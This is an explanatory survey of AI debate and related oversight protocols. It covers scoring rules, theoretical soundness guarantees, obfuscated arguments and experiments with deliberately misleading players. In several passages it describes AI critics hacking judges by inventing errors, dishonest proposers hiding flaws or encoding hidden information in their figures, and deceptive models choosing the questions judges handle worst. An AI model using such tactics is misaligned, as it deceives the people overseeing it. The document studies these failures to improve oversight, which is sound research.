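Ought (2020) followed these trials with a simpler experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert made a clearly true or clearly false claim about a review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert attacked every step using other quotations from the review. This expert resembled a debate critic in having to undermine true and false claims alike. Each participant judged one step without seeing the rest, and Ought rejected the whole argument if its weakest step failed.

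Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, and with cut-offs that Ought fitted to the data afterwards, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. The result was fragile because participants disagreed widely about the same steps. At a more ordinary cut-off, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Evans (2020) announced the work on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that no further updates had followed.

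In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that an essential piece of evidence was missing. The critic often couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent from the text. In another kind of case, the text contained the necessary context, but it was too spread out. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The review as a whole made it fairly clear that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation did.

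The formula takes the minimum over only the critiques that the rules permit. If the rules exclude the one critique that would refute a wrong answer, that answer keeps a high score however capable the critic is. Ought proposed fixing this by letting critics explain themselves in their own words.

Giving the critic more freedom also allows bad critiques, like the false claim about the pump's manufacturer. Kenton and colleagues found in early training runs that a critic with no word limit soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. They limited critiques to 150 words, and acknowledged that the limit could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. A designer can therefore fail by giving the critic too little freedom or too much, and the formula alone doesn't determine the right amount.

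### Three ways to score the critic

The critic's goal also depends on whether it has to defend an alternative. Suppose the judge divides its belief among four possible repairs for the pump.

Under the simplest rule, *attack only*, the critic's reward rises as the judge's belief in the proposer's answer falls. If the judge gives the proposer's repair 0.6 and the others 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the critic earns 0.4, even though no other repair got more than 0.2. The rule doesn't penalize criticism, so making the judge doubt everything is a good strategy, and a judge that faces such a critic may become less confident in right answers than it should be. The rule's advantage is that it works for open tasks, because a critic can point out a bug in a long program without writing a better one.

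Under the second rule, the critic *names a rival early*, after hearing the proposer's answer but before either side presents evidence. Its reward is the judge's final belief in the rival answer minus the final belief in the proposer's. Raising general doubt no longer helps the critic, because it lowers both beliefs. With the figures above, the best rival would give the critic a reward of 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4.

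But the critic can avoid that loss by naming the proposer's own answer. The two beliefs are then identical, so their difference stays zero and neither player has any reason to show the judge useful evidence. This is most likely when the proposer has a strong answer. The players would then agree on the right repair, but the judge would not learn why it was right. Forbidding the critic to copy works for a list of four repairs, but there is no dependable way to tell whether two essays or plans really differ.

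The third rule lets the critic name its rival answer after all the evidence is in. The critic can still score zero by copying the proposer's answer at that point, but it can't commit to that score earlier. Until the end, the critic has a reason to present evidence that might raise some rival above the proposer's answer, and the proposer has a reason to prevent this.

| Rule | Critic's reward | Main benefit | Main weakness |
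|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 1 minus belief in the proposer's answer | Needs no alternative answer | Rewards general doubt |
| Rival named early | Belief in the rival minus belief in the proposer's answer | Makes the critic defend something | Copying the answer removes any reason to give evidence |
| Rival named last | The same difference, with the rival chosen at the end | Keeps both players interested in the evidence | A dishonest critic can change its story to fit the evidence |

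The third rule's weakness can be serious. In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Committing to a digit limits what the liar can argue. Naming the rival last removes that limit when the proposer is right, which is also when the critic acts as the test adversary.

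Under all three rules, the critic can gain by attacking a right answer, or at least has nothing to lose. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a rule under which conceding can be the better choice. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one. If it does, the player who made the new argument gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes gets 0 for that turn.

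Suppose the debate stops with probability p after each turn, and a player considers a false attack that will convince the judge for now but that the opponent will certainly refute if the debate continues. The attack earns 1 point and loses 2 if refuted, so it is worth 1 − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the penalty were only 1 point, the same attack would be worth p, which is always positive, so players would lie in the hope that the debate stopped before the opponent could reply.

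The players' interests are no longer completely opposed, and Vojtech Kovarik, whose argument the essay quotes, warned that any departure from fully adversarial payoffs can give players a reason not to point out each other's flaws. The essay accepts that its game may have dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one. It also withdraws much of its case in a later note, because the judge cannot tell an honest debate from a dishonest one if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply. Ordinary debate has the same problem. In practice, preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

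### Does the critic inform the judge or test the answer?

Researchers give two explanations of how a critic helps, and they disagree about whether its honesty matters.

In AI debate, the critic is a source of information. In one example, the debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. The proposer says Alaska, and the critic says Bali, which sounds warmer. The proposer replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A person who stopped reading at Bali would have forgotten about the passport, and one who stopped at the proposer's reply might not have known about the faster service. Irving and colleagues compare the debate to a single game of Go between strong players, which gives evidence about a vast number of moves that nobody played.

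On this explanation, a critic's lies are a defect, and judge accuracy is the natural measure of success. The critic also needs knowledge that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues found that debate on finished models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the second explanation, the critic is a stress test. The proposer has to find an answer that survives attack, and the developer keeps the answer and discards the debate. This view underlies Kenton and colleagues' comparison of the critic to a defence attorney. The critic sees the answer before choosing its attack, and they regard this advantage as partly desirable because it makes the protocol conservative, in that an answer has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win. The natural measure is then the proposer's accuracy after training, and a critic that lies may still serve its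 purpose.

Their results fit this explanation better than the first. They told one critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction, and the critic ended up attacking just as a critic told to attack did. When they weakened the judge and prompted the critic to mislead, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet the proposer's accuracy rose to about the same peak as with an ordinary critic.

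That is good evidence that a critic needn't be honest to be useful, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is harmless. In the pump example, a lie that took 0.10 from each answer after the genuine objections would have left the right repair ahead by the same margin. The lie about the manufacturer took 0.40 from the right answer and nothing from the wrong one. The stress test works only if false critiques don't cancel the extra damage that true ones do to wrong answers. A critic that discredits every answer equally is also useless, because the proposer gets the same low reward whatever it says. Kenton and colleagues concede that the critic's judge hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence", partly because any limit that stops it might also block good objections.

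*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a role for later turns that neither explanation includes. It assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that would convince the judge that the argument is bad, and that a bad defeater has a defeater of its own. An opening argument may well fool the judge, and the later turns are meant to expose the dishonesty. The proposer could answer the claim about the manufacturer by producing the manual, and a critic who expected this would have less reason to make the claim. In a two-step debate the proposer cannot reply, so the judge has to recognise the false critique without the proposer's help.

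## What debate theory guarantees against a dishonest player

Longer debates let players answer each other's false statements. Since 2018, theorists have tried to prove that under suitable rules the honest player can always win. Such a proof would guarantee this against every dishonest strategy, including those that no test adversary has found, but only within a mathematical model of debate.

### Completeness and soundness

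Suppose the proposer says that the answer to a question is yes, and the critic disputes it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require two properties of the rules:

- *Completeness*: if the answer is yes, the proposer has an honest strategy that wins with probability at least c, whatever the critic does.
- *Soundness*: if the answer is no, the critic has an honest strategy that keeps the proposer's chance of winning to at most s, whatever the proposer does.

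Here c must be above one half and s below it. With c = 0.6 and s = 0.4, the honest player wins at least 60% of the time on either kind of question. Holding 101 debates on the same question and taking the majority verdict raises that to about 98%.

Soundness limits how often the judge accepts a false answer, and completeness limits how often it rejects a true one. Both are worst-case guarantees because they hold for every question and every strategy the dishonest player could use. But they assume the honest player follows a fixed strategy, so they don't cover a debate between two dishonest players or an honest player too weak to carry out that strategy. A proof that a winning strategy exists also doesn't show that training will find it.

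### Players with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues gave the first theorem of this kind in their 2018 proposal. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists roughly define feasible computation this way.

A judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, which are those an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One player who supplies evidence extends this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. The answer is then yes if *there is* an x that the judge accepts. A critic adds the second condition of the two-step debate, that the judge accepts x *for every* reply y. Longer debates keep alternating between the two phrases, which logicians call quantifiers:

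there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a second statement such that, for every reply to that, … the judge accepts.

The proposer moves at each "there is", because one good statement is enough, and the critic moves at each "for every", because the proposer's statement has to hold against every possible reply. A perfect proposer beats any critic if the whole sentence is true, and a perfect critic beats any proposer if it is false.

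Complexity theorists already knew that sentences of this form, with a polynomial number of turns, can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which a perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

One such problem is counting the prime numbers below 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the judge only has to check that the counts add up. After 64 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

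The critic has to know which half contains the error, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes. The theorem permits this because it puts no limit on either player's computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warned that a proposer much stronger than the critic might tell lies that the critic couldn't refute. It later turned out that this can also happen when the players are equally strong.

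### Flaws that neither player can find

The evidence came from *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), which reported on people debating physics problems in front of human judges. Each judge had passed a short critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so the debated problems were hard for them.

Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. The researchers responded with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know what was said afterward, so it can't tailor its answer to fit. The debaters were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

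They found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with a flaw that neither player can feasibly locate. Their simplest example is a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer says that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X. The critic knows that at least one claim is false but has no known way to always tell which, because a critic who could do that could also find the factors.

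Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because an honest player could explain to the judge why a flaw would be so hard to find here. Their general recipe is harder to spot. Say the proposer has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either player can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

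If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. So exactly one of the two is false, and neither player knows which. The proposer can defend each assertion with another such pair, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false. A critic who has to guess at every round will reach it about once in 1,024 debates.

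In the 2018 theorem, the critic wins by pointing to the flaw. A critic with limited computing power may know that a flaw exists but be unable to point to it, so the theorem, though correct, does not guarantee soundness for real players.

A judge who distrusts all long arguments will reject the true claims that need them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument tree expanded, there were already around 30 statements, and an error in any of many of them could overturn the conclusion. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument surely contains a mistake somewhere, and an honest critic has to say the same about an obfuscated argument. If the judge rejects both arguments, debate regains soundness but loses completeness.

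They concluded that when the players have limited computing power, the problems debate can solve shrink from PSPACE to roughly the class MA. For problems in MA, one player can write out a complete proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. The original hope was that a judge could trust arguments far too large to write out after looking at a single path through them. As far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments existed for every physics question they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can arise than of how often it would.

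### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the protocol in the 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by making the proposer write out its whole solution in steps that a person could check. The critic points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find a false step by working through the problem itself, so it needs little more computation than solving the problem would take. A dishonest player gains nothing from unlimited computing power, because it can't make a false step pass the check or a correct one fail it.

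Human judgments are rarely so clear-cut. The paper gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where reviewers may disagree about whether a study has serious flaws. The proposer states what share of people would call the study flawed, say three quarters. If the critic disputes the figure, the judge polls people, and the proposer wins if the result is close enough. Otherwise, a random draw with those odds decides whether the review treats the study as flawed.

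Irving and colleagues had worried that a dishonest player might choose the outcomes of such draws so that each looked plausible but the sequence as a whole was extremely unlikely. The 2024 protocol combines a random number from each player, so neither controls the draw.

Small errors in the stated shares can still add up. The theorem therefore requires that if no share is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times that amount. Averaging a thousand people's answers easily meets this condition, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because changing any one answer reverses the result.

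Under this condition the honest player wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgments is "constant", meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the task, T. But even with K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step, though a tighter proof might need far fewer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proposes a more exact measure of the judge's effort, which is the smallest number of bits of the debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

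The proposer also has to write out the full argument in steps that people can check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts that no person can follow. If it uses 1,000 shortcuts to solve a problem, and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. The players could avoid writing out nearly all of these steps by listing the shortcuts and expanding only the one the critic challenges. But the critic may know that one of the shortcuts gave a false result without knowing which, and then the argument is obfuscated again.

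The post explores a remedy that works in some cases and fails in others. The critic builds related problems around solutions it already knows, then asks the proposer to solve them. If the proposer can't, it probably can't solve its own sub-problems either.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things its safety case would need. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution that makes the critic's job easier. The proposer (called the prover in the paper) again splits a claim into sub-claims, and the critic (the estimator) gives a probability that each one is true. The proposer then picks a sub-claim and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

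In each round, the critic's probabilities for the sub-claims are compared with its earlier probability for the claim they support. In the last round, its probability is compared with human judgment. The proposer gains reward if it predicted the direction of the critic's error correctly and loses reward if it predicted wrongly. These gains and losses grow from round to round.

An obfuscated argument might have ten sub-claims, one of which is false, though neither player knows which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer has to pick one, and it is probably true, in which case the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The reward depends on the size of the error, so the proposer gains very little by obfuscating.

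The proof extends this to any dishonest proposer by showing that a critic with computation comparable to the proposer's can choose probabilities that the proposer can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. But the bound on that computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, and for ten sub-claims it includes a factor of about a million. The proof's procedure for constructing the critic also needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find such a critic some other way, and the first attempt to train language models in this protocol did not produce the behaviour the theory predicts.

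An honest proposer can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to its sub-claims and has a *stable* argument. The theorem defines an argument as stable if changes of less than ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by less than half of ε. This requirement prevents the critic from hiding a large lie about the conclusion in many small errors. For example, if a conclusion depends on ten true steps and the critic puts each at 90%, the conclusion drops to 35%, and the proposer gains little by exposing any one error. If a conclusion needs only three of five true pieces of evidence, putting each at 90% lowers it only to 99%.

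A dishonest proposer gains nothing from an unstable argument, so soundness doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make arguments stable by backing each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority. This adds a risk, because the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Ten articles that repeat one press release are only one piece of evidence, and a judge who counts them as ten may accept a false conclusion.

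In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it didn't solve the original examples. A proof that needs every step to be correct is unstable, so the theorem doesn't help an honest proposer who relies on one. Barnes would prefer a protocol that could detect when the players would quickly find a flaw if there were one, and accept long arguments in those cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

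The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If training reaches the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes, and honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, this is 96%, so a model that lied on ten carefully chosen questions in a thousand would still meet the standard.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

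*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same class of problems but is sound on every individual question. It too relies on arguments that can survive a few errors.

Their example is a claim about statistical method that both players agree to accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The proposer lists the papers that do. If the critic then shows that the argument is too fragile, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a paper from the list at random, and the debate moves on to that paper.

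If the proposer falsely claims that most of the papers support a conclusion and lists two thirds of them as support, at least a sixth of all the papers must be listed wrongly, because at most half support the conclusion. That is at least a quarter of the list, so a critic who checks one listed paper at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false entry. But if the proposer lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could have created the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure.

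*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures this fragility for any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion. A set of sub-claims is *sensitive* if changing the proposer's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. If each sub-claim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1, then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

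The critic picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that the proposer answered falsely form a sensitive set, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights sum to at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

With 66 papers listed out of 99, it takes 17 false entries to reverse the majority. Each listed paper therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. The same calculation gives the other rows:

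| Papers listed, out of 99 | False entries needed to reverse the majority | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The rules set a limit on ρ in advance. With a limit of 4, a proposer who lists 60 or 50 papers loses immediately. Even an honest proposer who lists 60 because exactly 60 papers support the claim loses, and would need a different argument to win. Completeness therefore holds only for questions that have an argument whose ρ is within the limit, while soundness holds for all questions.

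The claim that a particular paper is correct may also need splitting into sub-claims. Suppose the debate goes down three levels before the judge settles the last sub-claim, with ρ equal to 4 at each level. If the original claim is false, the critic follows a false sub-claim all the way down with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. An honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss in repeated runs justifies rejecting the claim. After 191 runs, the chance of seeing a loss is at least 95%, because (63/64)^191 is just under 0.05. Those runs need at most 191 human judgments about final sub-claims, whereas an exhaustive search of the tree would need 99³, or 970,299.

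More fragile arguments take more runs to check. Raising the limit to 50 would allow the argument with 50 papers, but at three levels it would take about 374,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a false claim. Adding levels also increases the number of runs needed. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, a single run has only about a one-in-a-million chance of catching a false claim.

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Suppose the tree has d levels, the sensitivity is ρ at every level, and the final sub-claims are all different. Then any method that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. For three levels, ρ = 4 and a 5% error rate, that is 58 judgments. The bound holds even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole tree.

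Suppose we change the human judgments on some final sub-claims that the method rarely checks, choosing them so that the right answer at the top changes too. The method can't detect the change unless it happens to check one of those sub-claims. When sensitivity is high, such a rarely checked set always exists. So a protocol can't use a cleverer search to avoid the extra questions that fragile arguments require, at least while questions to people are its only source of information about their judgment.

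The critic in this protocol only needs to know how the argument is structured, not which sub-claims are false, and then draw a random number. For a rule as simple as majority vote, ordinary software could do this without anyone training an honest critic. Most of the difficulty falls on the honest proposer, who has to find a sturdy argument and answer its sub-claims correctly.

### Which player adapts to the other

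Under the 2025 soundness guarantee, for prover-estimator debate, every proposer has some critic that keeps its reward low, but which critic works may depend on the proposer. The 2026 protocol has a much stronger guarantee, that a single critic strategy works against every proposer. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others.

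A strategy is *dominant* if no other strategy does better for the player, whatever the opponent does. Honest play is dominant for both players in the 2026 protocol. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is a weaker guarantee. In it, the leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower will see it and give the best response. In prover-estimator debate the proposer leads and the critic follows, so the critic's winning strategy may depend on the proposer's in complicated ways.

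Both players keep changing during training, so a critic that does well against one version of the proposer may do badly against the next. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to adapt. Li and colleagues say that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice, but their paper contains no training experiments.

When a tester freezes the critic and then trains a dishonest proposer against it, the proposer adapts last. In the 2025 theorem, the critic adapts last, so that theorem doesn't rule out frequent wins by the tester's proposer. The 2026 theorem does cover this test. If the proposer escapes more often than the theorem's bound allows, one of its assumptions must have failed, most likely the one about human judgment.

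### What the theorems assume about people

All these results treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. This is why the theorists want a second player. Classical theorems show that a single untrusted player can convince a quick judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but their proofs use the exact code of the computation. Nobody has the code for human judgment, and the theorems no longer hold when a computation can consult an arbitrary black box.

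Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that one player is enough in some cases. They object that debate relies on two equally capable players, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their main alternative, the judge spot-checks the human judgments that a single player reports. This works when changing a small fraction of the human judgments wouldn't change the final result. Li and colleagues note that this condition is a special case of limiting ρ, so a single player still needs arguments that survive a few errors.

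The 2025 guarantee holds only if the two players are closely matched. In the discussion under the post, Irving said that the critic must know what the proposer knows, as it would if, for example, the same model played both roles. A much stronger proposer could make arguments that the critic cannot handle.

A more basic assumption is that human judgments are correct. The 2026 model defines the right answer to a final sub-claim as whatever the oracle returns. People also have to recognise whether the sub-claims, if true, would settle the claim above them. If they reliably misjudge some kind of sub-claim, the protocol reaches the conclusion that their mistakes imply, which counts as a success under the theorem. The polling in doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement between people, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of them share.

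A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that safety depends on two conditions. First, people would have to reach a safe answer if they judged every branch of the argument, even with some errors. Second, debate would have to reach such an answer with less work. The theorems deal mainly with the second condition. If an argument exploits people's blind spots, an honest critic may have no objection that the judge would accept.

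Even when the verdict is correct, the players have some freedom in what they say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate with polled judgments, where the proposer's figures only have to be close enough to pass the judge's check. The proposer can therefore shift each figure slightly, in a pattern that carries information about something other than the question. No single shift is large enough to lose the debate, but the information adds up over many rounds. A debater arguing in ordinary language could do something similar by choosing which true points to make and how to frame them. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist across several rounds, which leaves the proposer less room but gives the judge more work.

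## Measuring a protocol with players told to mislead

The theorems assume that the honest player can carry out its strategy and that people's judgments are correct. Experiments are needed to measure how closely real players and judges meet these assumptions. The simplest is to tell a player to lie and count how often the judge believes it.

### The procedure

The experimenter chooses questions with known answers and adds a wrong answer to each. The wrong answers must be plausible, because an absurd one would make any judge look good. The story experiments used the wrong options that careful readers had rated as the best distractors. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead drew a wrong option at random from each multiple-choice question, which probably made their liars' job harder.

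A player then defends the wrong answer as persuasively as it can, and in a separate run it defends the right one. The judge knows the player may be lying but not whether it is. The experimenter reports how often the judge was right in each kind of run.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with a truthful consultant and 40% of the time with a misleading one. If the consultant misleads in half the sessions, average accuracy is 65%. If it misleads in 5% of them, the average is 87.5%, although neither the judge nor the protocol has changed. In general, if q is the share of sessions with a misleading consultant:

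average accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.9 − 0.5q

The experimenter chose q, so the average partly reflects that choice. Someone worried about a misleading model needs the 40%.

The average can also hide how trusting the judge is. A judge that believes every consultant scores 100% with truthful ones and 0% with liars, while one that tosses a coin scores 50% with both. If half the consultants lie, both judges average 50%, but only the first would be useful with an honest model, and it would be useless with a dishonest one.

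### Why assigned sides flatter debate

When two debaters must defend different answers and only one answer is right, every debate has one misleading player and one truthful one. Debate accuracy therefore already measures how well the judge handles a misleading player. In consultancy, the consultant argues for a wrong answer in only half the sessions, but nobody is there to contradict it when it does.

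If debate scores 80% and the consultancy in the example scores 65%, part of the difference may come from the debaters' replies to each other. The rest arises because a debate judge always hears the case for the correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that when debate beats such a consultancy, the result amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. One way to separate the two effects is *double consultancy*, in which the judge hears an expert for each answer but neither expert replies to the other.

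By the same formula, the comparison reverses when q is below 20%, because consultancy's average is then above debate's 80%. A user who expects the model to mislead in one session out of twenty would get more correct verdicts from consultancy. When the model does mislead, though, debate gives the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 40% for consultancy.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to argue well for falsehoods. An experimenter can imitate that outcome without any training by telling a consultant to defend a falsehood and counting how many judges accept it.

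Only the dishonest half of the sessions imitates the worst case. Michael and colleagues added the honest half so that each answer would start with even odds of being correct, as it does in debate. They acknowledged that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. The combined figure is therefore too pessimistic for a mostly honest model and too optimistic for a dishonest one.

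### How good were the liars?

Ought's 2020 experiment on film reviews shows why results need to be reported separately for true and false claims. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, and with the fitted cut-offs its method was right about 69% of the claims, but 14 of its 15 errors were rejections of true claims. Individual participants tended to believe what they read, and gave most steps an average probability above 50% even when the step was false. The method was strict because its rules took nearly the lowest judgment on each step and judged the whole claim by its weakest step.

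A low rate of successful lies can result from good oversight or from players who lie badly. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and Ought warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones.

Michael and colleagues therefore looked for skilled liars. Of their 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's undergraduate debate team, and separate leaderboards ranked people as honest and as dishonest debaters. Judges were right in 60% of sessions with dishonest consultants and 74% of consultancy sessions overall, so they must have been right in about 88% of sessions with honest consultants, if the two kinds were equally common. In debate they were right 84% of the time, slightly less often than with honest consultants and much more often than with dishonest ones. By the same calculation as before, consultancy would have had the higher average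 if consultants had lied in fewer than about one session in seven. These figures are rough because there were only 96 human consultancies.

Wrong verdicts had different causes in the two protocols. In consultancy, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of them. In debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46%, and the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie, in 25%. Michael and colleagues expect that more skilled players would make the consultancy problem worse but overlook less evidence in debate. They acknowledge that debate may have succeeded partly because the dishonest debaters made mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to find, because a researcher would have to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

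When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so consultancy looked safer than it had with people. In consultancies, judges did better when GPT-4 was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges often caught it, whereas a truthful consultant could never fully dispel their doubts. Anyone who had tested only with GPT-4 might have mistaken its poor lying for evidence that consultancy resists deception.

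*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used more persuasive liars on the same kind of story question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model given a second prompt picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Both protocols had a total limit of 900 words.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy, even split | Debate |
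|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The language-model judge gained almost nothing from consultancy. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers on the 2023 experiment, suggests this was because the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believed 90% of consultants regardless of what they said would be right 90% of the time with truthful ones, 10% with liars and 50% overall. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy may therefore reflect an unusually gullible judge. The lead was 10 points with human judges, which seems a better measure of what the second expert contributed.

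These liars were also handicapped by their training, which had made them inclined to be honest, and by software that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and revised the prompts to reduce this. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. When they removed the quotations, judges became less accurate in both protocols, because a player with a wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which it was right.

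Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the players were, and found that more persuasive players raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. But even their strongest dishonest players were ordinary models following a prompt, with the best of several attempts kept.

### Wrong answers that a model chooses

Kenton and colleagues also tested models defending answers they had chosen themselves, as a model in use will mostly do. Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultants and debaters. With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On text questions with nothing hidden, a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than with no help.

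Kenton and colleagues evaluated *open consultancy* by reusing the sessions in which the consultant happened to be assigned the answer it would have chosen. Its choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they did very well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

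In *open debate*, an opponent defends whichever answer the first debater didn't choose. With the opponent, judges were a little less accurate when the first debater was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still had higher overall accuracy on questions with a hidden text, because its consultant was usually right. As in the invented example, the protocol with the better average was much worse when the model was wrong.

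Judges were also less accurate when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been told to defend one. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. A consultant told to lie is given questions regardless of difficulty, so it often has to defend a falsehood that is easy to spot. A deceptive model could instead pick the questions where the judge was weakest. Accuracy against consultants told to lie is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy against models that are mistaken or deceptive.

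Elasky and colleagues (2026) did not require either debater to lie. A proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic chose whether to agree. The study compared this form of debate with open consultancy for five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions; the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

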